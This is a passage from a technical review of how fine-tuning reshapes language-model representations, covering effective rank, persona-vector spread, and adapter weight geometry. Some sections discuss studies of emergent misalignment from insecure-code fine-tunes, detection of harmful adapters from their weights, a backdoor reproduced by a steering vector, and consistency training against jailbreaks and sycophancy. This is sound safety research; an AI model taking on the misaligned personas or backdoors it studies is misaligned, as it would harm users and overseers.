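Their power law still gives a rough idea of how flat the spectrum in Qwen2.5-1.5B must be. If the eigenvalues followed the law across all 1,536 dimensions, an effective rank of 0.74 of the dimensions would require an exponent of about 0.54, and 0.58 would require about 0.66. An exponent of 1 would give 0.15. The variance in a base model at 0.74 is therefore spread unusually evenly, which is surprising given how often a few directions dominate a language model's representations. The fitted exponents or raw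 eigenvalues for both models would show whether their spectra differ that much.

The exponent is also safer than the share for comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model can have a lower share even when its spectrum is equally steep. With an exponent of 1, the effective rank is 15 percent of the width in a model of width 1,536 but 11 percent in a model of width 4,096.

Even with identical formulas, the two studies measure quite different things.

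| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B, trained into Tülu 3.1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Training method | Presumably full-parameter | Rank-16 LoRA |
| Texts | 15,000 web passages | 12,000 prompts with reference answers |
| Tokens | Last token of each passage | Sample of tokens from the texts |
| Layers | Final layer | All layers; one value per checkpoint in the table |
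| Effect of SFT on rank | Rise | Fall at all four main stages |
| Effect of RLVR on rank | Fall | Not tested |

The choice of text could plausibly reverse the direction of the change in effective rank. Liu and colleagues' prompts and answers resemble the training data, and SFT may teach a model to process all such answers in a similar way. Web passages don't have that format, so SFT could make representations of answers less varied while leaving those of web text as varied as before, or more so. The layer also matters. Li and colleagues found their three phases at intermediate layers too, but that finding concerns pre-training, not SFT.

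The diversity of the training data is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. Tülu's SFT data cover many tasks, whereas most stages in the LoRA chain cover one. But the first stage in the chain used general instructions and also lowered the rank, so narrow data cannot explain the whole disagreement. Running both sets of texts through the same Tülu checkpoints, at the same layers and tokens, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement.

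### A steady rank in a sentence encoder

Training can also change distances a lot without changing effective rank. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, studied a model that turns a word or sentence into a single vector. They trained it to match synonyms with each other and terms with their definitions, using pairs from a set of 3.3 million. The loss pulled matching texts together and pushed non-matching ones apart. In most versions, the loss also pushed terms away from hard negatives, which are definitions altered to be wrong, for example by inserting "not".

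They measured anisotropy, the mean cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs of texts, along with effective rank. Each trained version is a single run.

| How the model forms the vector | Training | Anisotropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over final-layer tokens | None | 0.126 | 247.0 |
| Mean over final-layer tokens | With hard negatives | 0.012 | 247.2 |
| Weighted mean of last four layers | None | 0.303 | 177.0 |
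| Weighted mean of last four layers | Without hard negatives | 0.166 | 193.9 |
| Weighted mean of last four layers | With hard negatives | 0.015 | 239.4 |

In the first pair of rows, anisotropy fell by 90 percent while effective rank stayed at about 247. This could happen if the vectors lost a component they all shared, as in the earlier example of four vectors on a cross. For vectors scaled to length 1, the total variance, which measures their spread, is roughly 1 minus the mean cosine, so it rose by 13 percent, from about 0.87 to 0.99.

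The training also increased how often the model scored the correct definition above its negation, from 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, to 98 percent. Effective rank barely changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed this improvement.

Mohr and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rearranges the existing space without expanding it. That holds for the first way of forming the vector but not for the second, where rank rose from 177 to 239 with hard negatives. Some of this rise may come from the weights on the four layers, which were equal before training and learned during it. Earlier layers are much more anisotropic, so shifting weight to the last layer would raise the rank even if the layers themselves stayed the same.

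The values near 247 are also not directly comparable with those for chat models, because Mohr and colleagues' written definition of effective rank uses singular values. Unlike SFT's loss, an encoder's loss acts directly on the similarities between vectors. The experiment therefore shows that spread and effective rank can diverge in a trained network, but not how often this happens when developers fine-tune a chat model.

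### Rank on general text and spread among personas

Effective rank on general text depends on variation from every source, including topic, grammar, language and position in a sentence, whereas spread among personas depends only on the differences between a set of role vectors. The persona directions may carry only a small part of the variance in general text. If so, the personas could move much closer together with almost no effect on effective rank.

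Directions with little variance can still matter. OLMo-2 7B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.970 to 0.155 when Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions of greatest variance, but was 0.966 when they removed only those ten. The strongest directions were neither sufficient nor necessary for this task. Distinctions between characters could likewise depend on directions that contribute little to the total variance.

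Even if personas and general text vary along exactly the same axes, one update can change their ranks in opposite directions. In an invented model with four axes, general text has a variance of 1 along each, so its effective rank is 4. The personas differ mostly along the first axis, with variances of 4, 1, 1 and 1, so their effective rank is 3.17. Suppose fine-tuning then halves all distances along the first axis and leaves the others unchanged.

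| | Variances before | Variances after | Total variance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 1, 1, 1 | 4 → 3.25 | 4.00 → 3.62 |
| Personas | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 → 4 | 3.17 → 4.00 |

The rank on general text falls by 10 percent, while the rank among personas rises by 26 percent. The personas' total variance falls by 43 percent. Stretching the first axis instead of shrinking it would have lowered both ranks. A rise in rank on web text after SFT, as in Tülu, is therefore possible whether the same model's personas come to vary along more directions or fewer.

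## Adapters trained on different objectives from the same base model

If part of fine-tuning's effect is generic, different fine-tunes of one base model should share that part, and the rest should depend on the data or the objective. Four studies from 2026 compare such fine-tunes by the direction in which activations or weights moved, or by whether a classifier can identify the objective afterwards. None measures the spread of a set of concept or persona vectors.

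### Secure and insecure code along two axes

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* has the clearest design. It includes eight kinds of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tune, one for each combination of two starting models (pre-trained and instruction-tuned), two datasets (the insecure and secure code described earlier) and two methods (LoRA and full-parameter SFT). The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and α = 64 and covered all linear layers. Every run made one pass over 6,000 examples, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full SFT.

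The researchers ran a fixed set of texts through each fine-tuned model and through the model it started from. The difference between the two mean activations is the drift, Δ. They computed the cosine between Δ and each of two directions in the late layers. The alignment axis points from the pre-trained model's activations to the instruction-tuned model's, so a negative cosine means movement back towards the pre-trained model. The persona axis points from activations on aligned answers to activations on misaligned ones. The two axes are nearly perpendicular (average absolute cosine about 0.05).

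| Starting model | Data | Method | Alignment axis | Persona axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Insecure | LoRA | −0.75 | +0.11 |
| Instruction-tuned | Secure | LoRA | −0.78 | 0.00 |
| Instruction-tuned | Insecure | Full SFT | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Instruction-tuned | Secure | Full SFT | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.05 |
| Pre-trained | Insecure | LoRA | +0.24 | +0.15 |
| Pre-trained | Secure | LoRA | +0.12 | −0.01 |
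| Pre-trained | Insecure | Full SFT | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Pre-trained | Secure | Full SFT | −0.19 | 0.00 |

All four fine-tunes moved the instruction-tuned model back towards the pre-trained model, and their drifts had almost the same cosine with the alignment axis. The squared cosine gives the share of the squared drift that lies along an axis, which was roughly 56 to 64 percent for the alignment axis and about 1 percent at most for the persona axis. The drift was about twice as long after full SFT as after LoRA.

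This shared movement is a good candidate for generic change, but it has not been shown to follow from fine-tuning in general. Both datasets consist of code, and the researchers trained every model on plain text without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Pre-training uses mostly plain text, so the format alone might move an instruction-tuned model back towards the pre-trained one. Training on the same examples in chat format would test this. The movement also depends on the starting model. Fine-tunes of the pre-trained model moved less along the axis, and LoRA and full SFT moved them in opposite directions.

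The persona axis separates the insecure-code and secure-code datasets, but only under LoRA. Over five seeds of the instruction-tuned model, insecure-code adapters moved 7.9 ± 1.2 units towards misaligned answers, while secure-code adapters moved 0.4 ± 1.2. The results for the pre-trained model were similar, at 8.6 ± 1.4 and 0.2 ± 0.8. The researchers derived the axis from LoRA models trained on insecure code, which favours those models, but a gap this large across repeated runs is unlikely to be noise.

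After full SFT, the instruction-tuned model moved away from misaligned answers whichever dataset the researchers used. In the first seed, insecure code appeared to have twice the effect of secure code, with cosines of −0.10 and −0.05. Over four seeds, the means were −0.073 and −0.065, and the gap was −0.008 ± 0.032. Most of the geometric results in earlier sections rest on a single pair of runs, so they could be misleading in the same way.

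LoRA rank also affects how much of the drift is specific to the data. On insecure code, the cosine with the persona axis fell from +0.17 at rank 1 to +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, with one run per rank. The share of misaligned answers also fell, from 10.4 to 5.1 to 1.3 percent. The researchers think a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it uses a misaligned character the model already has. In Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, misalignment stayed at about 2 percent or less at every rank, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

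### How much harmful fine-tunes have in common

The same study compares persona axes from four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. The researchers first whitened the activation space, rescaling it so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. This stops a few high-variance directions from making unrelated vectors look alike. After whitening, the code and medical axes had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports axes from 0.57 to 0.04.

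When the researchers retrained the insecure-code adapter with new seeds, the resulting axes had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. Seed variation alone therefore cannot explain the low cosines between datasets, at least if the other three datasets vary as little between seeds as insecure code does. The training methods also differ, since the code axis comes from LoRA models and the other three come from full SFT. This difference is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the one sizeable overlap is between a LoRA axis and a full-SFT axis.

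Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 between independently trained misaligned adapters, which suggests a much larger common component. The two results do not contradict each other, because Nadaf used a smaller Qwen2.5 model, LoRA throughout and a different way of finding the direction. But they show that the estimated overlap between fine-tunes depends heavily on the measure.

Nadaf also has evidence that benign and harmful training have much in common from the first step. For a set of prompts unrelated to the training data, he measured how strongly the model prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one. To measure how far the first optimiser step on each dataset would move that preference, he computed the cosine between the step and the direction in weight space that raises the preference fastest. A random step has a cosine of about 0.000003.

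| Data for the first step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |

Every training step on real text pushed the model towards the misaligned answers, and ordinary chat pushed slightly harder than insecure code. The push specific to harmful intent was much smaller. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code framed as teaching material, and the version without the teaching framing pushed harder in 69 percent of 75 prompt groups. The average difference was about 7 percent of the push the two versions had in common.

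The common push cannot be what causes misalignment, because ordinary chat training also produces this push. Nadaf notes that the finished updates of three published misaligned adapters point in this direction less than a first training step on ordinary chat does. The measurement concerns answer probabilities, so it does not show whether concept vectors moved closer together.

### Recognising the objective from an adapter's weights

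*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tests whether an adapter's training objective can be identified from its weights. The study uses 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Four came from an earlier pilot, and the other 34 fall into five groups.

| Group | How Paul made the adapters | Number |
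|---|---|---|
| Healthy | SFT on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, with different seeds | 10 |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO with harmful answers preferred | 8 |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO with unhelpful answers preferred | 6 |
| Refusal steering | Activation differences written into the adapter without training | 6 |
| Sycophancy steering | The same, kept for a later test | 4 |

Paul multiplied out each update BA and computed its singular values and singular vectors, which give the strengths and directions of its components. The features describe the update's size, how even its singular values are, and how closely its main directions match those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then used logistic regression on these features to try to distinguish the groups.

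Paul reports the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC on held-out adapters was 1.00 for all six pairings of the first four groups.

The test sets were too small for the perfect score to be strong evidence. The hardest comparison, between the two kinds of inverted DPO, had five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The adapters in each DPO group were also not independent, because they shared a random seed and a sample size of 200 training examples and differed mainly in the number of steps, from 50 to 2,000. The training set therefore contained adapters very similar to those in the test set. Training on several samples of conversations per objective, each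 with its own seed, would show whether the classifier recognises the objective or only a particular run.

A principal component analysis of the full updates supported the same conclusion without a classifier. The first component, which explained 20.6 percent of the variance, completely separated the two DPO objectives and was unrelated to the number of steps. The second correlated with the number of steps (rank correlation 0.59) but did not separate the objectives. These adapters therefore differed more by dataset than by length of training, although the lack of independence limits this result too.

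Another weakness of the comparisons with healthy adapters is that every healthy adapter came from SFT and every harmful one from DPO or steering, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the training method. DPO adapters trained on the original preferences would have been the right benign control.

The most useful result for the question of compression is that the size and effective rank of the weight updates did not identify the training objective. In the pilot, after 600 steps of DPO, both were within 4 percent of the healthy average, although the models' behaviour had diverged most by then. In the main experiment, features for direction had coefficients about ten times as large as those for the evenness of the singular values, and thirty times as large as those for size. Two adapters can therefore have almost the same effective rank but change the model in different directions.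 Effective rank here describes the weight update, not the model's representations.

### Failure across training methods

A classifier trained to separate DPO adapters from healthy ones failed on the steering adapters, giving every one a lower score for harmful drift than any DPO adapter (AUC 0.00). This result doesn't establish Paul's conclusion that DPO and steering push the weights in opposite directions relative to the healthy adapters. The steering adapters could lie between the healthy and DPO adapters, or differ from both in ways the classifier never learned.

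The steering adapters were also broken. Models using them repeated meaningless tokens at every strength Paul tried, and GPT-4o judged none of 300 responses harmful. The classifier's failure shows that a classifier trained on one kind of adapter can be useless on another, but not how SFT and DPO adapters would compare if both worked and had the same objective.

Paul also compared the weight updates with the models' activations. Linear classifiers trained on the activations identified the objective perfectly at every layer, but each classifier's direction was nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the weight update at the same layer. The absolute cosine averaged 0.015, about what two random directions would give in this model's 3,072 dimensions, and the largest was 0.098.

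However, this comparison was almost certain to give cosines near zero. Paul used the left singular vectors of each update, which describe the output of a query or value matrix, while the activation classifiers work on the residual stream, which has different coordinates. An adapter's outputs reach the residual stream only after further attention steps and another matrix, so the cosines could be close to zero even if the adapter caused the entire difference in activations. A fairer test would compare the activation direction with the change that the adapter makes to the residual stream.

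### Single-task fine-tunes of Gemma

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares four tasks using full-parameter SFT on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. The tasks are logical inference between sentences (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusal of harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and structured tool calls. Chopra does not report repeating the runs with different seeds.

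Chopra used sparse autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection to see what had changed, and kept them fixed throughout. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name. The table compares activations and features before and after training, at an early layer (7) and a late layer (22) of the model's 26.

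| Task | Training examples | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activation cosines may be high only because the activations share a large common component, as in the earlier example of four vectors on a cross. If the common component has length 10 and a perpendicular, distinctive one has length 2, fine-tuning can rotate the distinctive one by 90 degrees and still leave a cosine of 0.96. The feature cosines are more sensitive to such changes, but they can also exaggerate them, because a small change in the activation can move a feature across the threshold at which it switches on.

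All four tasks changed the features more at layer 22 than at layer 7, but the change at layer 7 was more concentrated. After subtracting the average change, Chopra found that a single direction carried 68 to 89 percent of the remaining variance at layer 7 and only 17 to 33 percent at layer 22. This pattern appears in every task, so it might be generic, but a few tokens with very large activations could also produce it by dominating the variance. Either way, the percentages describe the dimensionality of the change, not that of the representations after training.

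To find which features each task affected, Chopra then nudged the original model's activations along the main directions of change, recorded which features switched on or off, and had a language model sort the most affected ones into seven categories. At layer 22, code features made up 20 to 40 percent of these for every task, including logical inference and mathematics. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to its purpose.

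These percentages come from very short lists. The 40 percent for logical inference is four features out of ten, and the 25 percent for mathematics is five out of twenty. We would also need to know how common code features are in the whole dictionary. If a quarter of all features concern code, we would expect about a quarter of the affected ones to concern code even if fine-tuning affected features at random. The categories also match the tasks only loosely. For refusal training, safety features made up two of the thirty features listed at layer 7 and none of the ten at layer 22.

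Chopra also claims that refusal training is unusual because it affects three times as many features at layer 7 as at layer 22. These counts follow from how he compiled the lists. For each direction that switched an unusually large number of features, he kept the ten features that switched most often. Refusal training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so its counts were 30 and 10. The cosines in the table suggest that refusal training, like the other tasks, changed layer 22 far more than layer 7.

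Differences between the tasks may also come from the test texts. Chopra tested each model on held-out examples of its own task, so the input was mathematics for the mathematics model and harmful requests for the refusal model. Running all four models on the same mixture of texts would separate the effect of training from that of the input.

Interpreting LoRA adapters through a base model's autoencoder is riskier still. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Gemma 2 9B on the same 10,000 general instructions, with one seed. It then passed the difference between adapted and original activations through an autoencoder trained on the original model. The reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself at all six layers and all four ranks, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. This was partly expected, because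 the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them.

Prasanth K also trained new autoencoders on the differences and compared their features with the original ones. On average, a new feature's closest match among the original features had a cosine of 0.07, which he takes as a sign that adapters use largely new structure. He gives the expected cosine for random directions as zero, but that is the value for a single pair. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. These results therefore do not show that the new features were systematically related to the old ones, and they may mean that many of the new features had learned very little.

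Raising the adapters' rank gave them more capacity but hardly changed how far they moved the activations. At layer 38, the average distance moved was 321 at rank 4 and 331 at rank 32, with α/r held constant.

### New directions for word senses

Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, asked whether LoRA creates new directions or reshapes existing ones when a model is trained on word-sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. They found that LoRA learned new directions for telling senses apart, mainly in the middle layers and at the tokens most important for the task. They say this explains why the adapted models did well on the kind of text they had trained on but transferred poorly to other kinds.

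In the misalignment results, by contrast, a classifier could already read the persona direction from the pre-trained Qwen2.5-32B, with an AUC of about 0.89. LoRA may therefore strengthen an existing direction when it can, and create one when a task needs a distinction the model lacks. These changes could affect dimensionality differently, since a new direction can add a dimension to a set of vectors, while strengthening an existing one can concentrate the variance. But neither result shows what happened to the total variance of the word senses or the personas.

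### The missing test of spread

No published experiment appears to have trained LoRA adapters on several unrelated datasets from one base model and then measured the spread of concept or persona vectors in each. The closest is the small study of misaligned models and controls, which measured the participation ratio in three to five fine-tunes per family. But all of its fine-tunes were narrow, and it computed each model's vectors from that model's own answers.

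The direction of the average drift cannot replace this measurement, because averaging removes the differences between vectors. Suppose two personas lie at 0 and 10 along some axis. One fine-tune moves both by 4, to 4 and 14, so their distance stays at 10. Another moves only the first, by 8, so the distance falls to 2. The average drift is 4 in both cases. Likewise, the four fine-tunes of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B could have very similar average drift along the alignment axis even if their personas moved closer together in some and further apart in others.

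Even if a classifier can recognise an adapter's training objective from its weights, that objective could likewise have any effect on spread, or none. For example, Paul's adapters might all compress the same concepts by the same amount, but each along different directions.

The Qwen2.5-32B runs would be a good starting point for the missing test, since they include five LoRA seeds each for secure and insecure code. Running one fixed list of persona prompts through them would show how much total variance and participation ratio differ between seeds, and whether they differ more between the two datasets. The test would still need adapters trained on unrelated material, such as recipes, translations or ordinary conversation, to rule out an effect of training on code.

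## How an arbitrary update can shrink or widen the spread

Two persona vectors that start 10 units apart can end up 10 or 2 units apart after the same average drift. For two or more vectors, an identity gives the exact condition under which fine-tuning shrinks the spread, which helps distinguish the possible causes of compression.

### The spread identity

Let mᵢ be the deviation of vector i from the mean of its set before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifts the vector by dᵢ, and eᵢ = dᵢ − d̄ is that shift minus the average shift. The mean of the set moves by d̄, so the new deviation is mᵢ + eᵢ. Summing the squared lengths gives

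Σ‖mᵢ + eᵢ‖² = Σ‖mᵢ‖² + 2Σ mᵢ·eᵢ + Σ‖eᵢ‖²

Dividing both sides by n − 1 gives the new total variance on the left.

If every vector shifts by the same amount, all the eᵢ are zero and the spread stays the same, whatever the size of the shift. If the shifts differ, Σ‖eᵢ‖² is positive and adds to the spread. The spread falls only if Σ mᵢ·eᵢ is negative and its magnitude is more than half of Σ‖eᵢ‖², which requires the vectors, on balance, to move towards their mean.

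If a representation lies at distance 10 from the mean, a shift of length 2 at right angles to its deviation raises the squared deviation from 100 to 104. A shift of length 1 towards the mean shortens the deviation by 10 percent and lowers the squared deviation to 81. Both shifts together give 85, and the perpendicular shift would need a length of about 4.4 to cancel the effect of the shift towards the mean.

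Independent random shifts therefore widen the spread. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±1/64 with any given deviation. If the deviation has length 10 and the shift has length 2, the term 2mᵢ·eᵢ is around ±0.6, while |eᵢ|² always adds 4. Over 1,000 independent shifts, the 2mᵢ·eᵢ terms average nearly zero.

The same weights produce every persona's shift, so similar personas shift in similar ways rather than independently. Suppose the personas vary equally along ten axes and the update acts as a random linear map on those axes. If the shifts have a typical length of 2, the mean squared deviation rises by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so roughly one such update in six shrinks the spread. At a typical length of 1, the average rise is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so nearly one update in three shrinks it. Small updates can shrink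 or widen the spread by chance, so a slight contraction in a single run is weak evidence of a systematic pull.

### Shared shifts and normalisation

A shared shift can still reduce the differences that the next layer receives, because most current transformers rescale each vector before a layer uses it. Suppose all the vectors have length L, and fine-tuning adds the same component, also of length L, at right angles to all of them. Each vector now has length √2 L. Normalisation divides each vector by √2 to bring its length back to L, so the distances between vectors fall by 29 percent and total variance by half. The participation ratio does not change.

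If the added component is ρ times as long as the original vectors, normalisation divides the deviations by √(1 + ρ²). This shrinks them by 11 percent for ρ = 0.5 but only 0.5 percent for ρ = 0.1, so the added component has to be long to have much effect. Normalisation can also widen the spread. For example, vectors of length 10 might each consist of a shared part of length 8 and a deviation of length 6. Halving the shared part shortens the vectors to 7.2, and rescaling them to 10 makes the deviations 39 percent longer.

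This effect is absent from the raw residual stream at the layer where the shift occurs. It first appears in the normalised input to the next layer, and may reach the raw vectors as later layers add outputs that differ less. None of the studies described so far compared the spread of persona vectors before and after normalisation. In Puri and Prakash's Llama reward model, distances fell to about a seventh. Normalisation alone is unlikely to explain that result, because the shared component would have to be almost seven times as long as the original vectors.

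There is good evidence that shared shifts can produce much of a fine-tune's effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who found that single-layer adapters in Gemma pushed activations along one line, also trained fixed steering vectors from scratch. Adding the same vector to every input reproduced the broad generalisation they had seen with LoRA. This also worked for a backdoor, a behaviour that should appear only after a trigger, so a constant shift can have different effects in different contexts. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that, on mathematical reasoning, trained steering vectors came close to full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. Neither result concerns the spread of personas, but a fine-tune that worked mainly through a shared shift would leave the spread unchanged where the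 shift occurs.

### Training answers in one voice

The most intuitive explanation for a pull towards the mean, the single-voice hypothesis, is that every answer in the training data has the same voice. If the right answer never depends on the persona, a model can lower its loss by ignoring the persona.

A toy model shows how the pull could arise. Let the answer depend on a representation x only through the number w·x, where w is a vector of length 1, and let the target be the same for every persona. Once the average answer is right, the remaining squared error for persona i is (w·mᵢ)². A small step of size η that moves the representation against the gradient of half this error gives

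eᵢ = −η(w·mᵢ)w, so mᵢ·eᵢ = −η(w·mᵢ)²

The product is never positive, so the step pulls the personas together, but only along w. With η = 0.1, the variance along w falls by 19 percent. Differences between personas that do not affect the answer remain.

However, training adjusts weights, and it can reach the same loss by changing w instead. Later layers would then stop using the persona information, while the persona vectors stayed as far apart as before. A model can therefore ignore its persona without having compressed its persona vectors.

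Consistency training comes closest to a deliberate test. In the version called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a model first answers a clean prompt. Developers then train it to give the same answer y to variants x of that prompt, with the loss

L(θ) = −Σₓ log p_θ(y | x)

Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the residual stream on the variants to match the residual stream on the clean prompt, so its loss directly rewards moving the variants' activations towards a common point. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared ACT with BCT. ACT had been expected to work better, but BCT defended more strongly against jailbreaks. The two methods had similar effects on sycophancy, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which also cites work that used consistency training to reduce persona drift.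 Training on one answer can thus make behaviour less dependent on context, but these behavioural results don't show whether BCT also draws the activations together.

*Point of Order* (2025) studies language models that simulate speakers in civic deliberation. Models without fine-tuning needed detailed prompts to stay in character. Models fine-tuned on data that contained the speakers' own styles depended much less on the prompt and still imitated their speakers well. Lower dependence on the prompt therefore does not necessarily mean that a model's characters have merged, since the model may have learned a character through training.

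Ordinary fine-tuning data often contains no persona prompts, so the single voice must generalise from the default character to the others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how far a learned behaviour spreads based on how the persona in the training context relates to the default one. It cites a case in which a quirk spread from one persona throughout a deployed model.

Costa and Vicente's questionnaire results give the hypothesis mixed support. In GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, different personas' answers became more alike after fine-tuning on secure code, as expected under the hypothesis. They became less alike after fine-tuning on insecure code, even though the training answers there are also written in the voice of a single programming assistant. Uniform data is evidently not enough to make personas converge. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions and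 personas, one with answers in character and the other with all answers in one voice, and compare Σ mᵢ·eᵢ.

### Repeated use of a few directions

Liu and colleagues propose that later training stages keep writing into directions that earlier stages used. Their derivation is the matrix version of the spread identity. If the rows of M are the deviations mᵢ and the rows of E are the eᵢ, the covariance C becomes

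C′ = C + (MᵀE + EᵀM + EᵀE)/(n − 1)

The sum of the diagonal entries gives the change in total variance. When several stages have similar E, EᵀE keeps adding variance along the same axes, which come to dominate the others. The participation ratio then falls while the total variance rises, so this mechanism reduces the number of effective dimensions without bringing the vectors closer together. This argument neglects the cross terms MᵀE + EᵀM, which could cancel the growth in variance.

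Repeated use does not always lower the participation ratio either. Adding a little variance to an axis with eigenvalue λⱼ lowers the ratio only if

λⱼ > Σλᵢ² / Σλᵢ

For the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, this threshold is 30/10 = 3. Adding variance to the longest axis lowers the ratio, and adding it to either of the two shortest raises it. If several stages strengthen the same weak direction, they could therefore keep increasing the effective dimensionality until that direction passes the threshold.

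In Liu and colleagues' chain of LoRA stages, the overlap between updates rose from 0.24 after general SFT to 0.51 after safety SFT, then dropped to 0.38 after the refresh. Random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 1,536-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.01, so the stages seem to have reused directions. Effective rank moved in the opposite direction, but we can't tell from a single chain which change caused the other. Liu and colleagues propose a penalty on overlap that could test this, but don't report values for its effect on rank.

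Individual adapters also seem to rely on few directions. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on the last four layers of two 3-billion-parameter models. They then froze the output directions each adapter had learned and continued training with only the top few. Accuracy was highest with two or four directions per matrix in all twelve combinations of three reasoning benchmarks, two models and two seeds. This makes it plausible that adapters for different tasks reuse the same directions, but only a comparison of such adapters could show that they do.

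### Cross-entropy dynamics

The SFT loss is a cross-entropy, and Li and colleagues derive how gradient descent on it changes the strength of each direction in their linear toy model. Let σᵢ be the singular value of direction i, which measures how strongly the features vary along it. With matched starting conditions,

dσᵢ/dt = −ηgᵢσᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ measures how much more the predictions vary along that direction than the targets do. If the targets vary more, gᵢ is negative and the direction grows. If every persona has the same target but the predictions still differ, gᵢ is positive and the direction shrinks. The single-voice pull is thus a special case of this equation.

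Variance concentrates in the strong directions only if they grow by a larger factor than the weak ones, as they do in the last phase of the simulation described earlier. The proportionality to σᵢ is not enough by itself, because if gᵢ is the same for every direction, all of them grow by the same factor, and the participation ratio and effective rank stay constant.

The derivation assumes that the model is linear and that training on one example leaves its outputs for the others unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and they did not test the equation on a language model being fine-tuned.

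### What LoRA's rank limits

At a single matrix, as explained earlier, a rank-r adapter changes the output in at most r dimensions. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, the adapter can cancel the variation there along r directions at most, so the total variance that remains is at least

λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …

An adapter's low rank hardly limits its effect on persona vectors, since at most 19 directions carried 70 percent of their variance in Lu and colleagues' chat models. A rank-32 adapter on a single matrix could in principle remove all of that variance, if the matrix's inputs contained enough information about the persona. The adapter could also use the same directions to move the personas apart, so low rank does not force compression.

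The limit of r dimensions no longer holds across several layers, even without the nonlinear steps between them. For example, a model with 4,096-entry vectors and 64 layers might have rank-32 adapters on the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. Together, these adapters can write in up to 2 × 64 × 32 = 4,096 independent directions, enough to span the whole space. Adapters on query matrices change which tokens the model attends to, so their effects can extend beyond r dimensions even in their own layer.

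### Weight spectra after LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA and full-parameter training can solve the same task but change the weights quite differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. It calls a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

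LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of LLaMA2-7B's matrices at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none and mostly made small changes to existing directions. At rank 2,048, LoRA trained on mathematics looked much like full fine-tuning. The difference between the methods also depends on the data and on how many directions are counted. Across whole matrices of models trained on code, the two methods had similar distributions of intruder dimensions.

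In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to each of the original singular vectors. If an update adds a strong component along such a vector, a new singular vector, or intruder dimension, appears near the top of the spectrum. In the smaller RoBERTa model, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, as did fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to 2r. Changing the random seed made little difference across the five seeds tested. The LLaMA2 comparisons use released checkpoints, with one model for each setting.

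Intruder dimensions also interfere with the model's earlier knowledge. For a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B adapter trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pre-training text, and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1 percent. In RoBERTa, weakening neighbouring original directions instead of intruder dimensions made forgetting worse.

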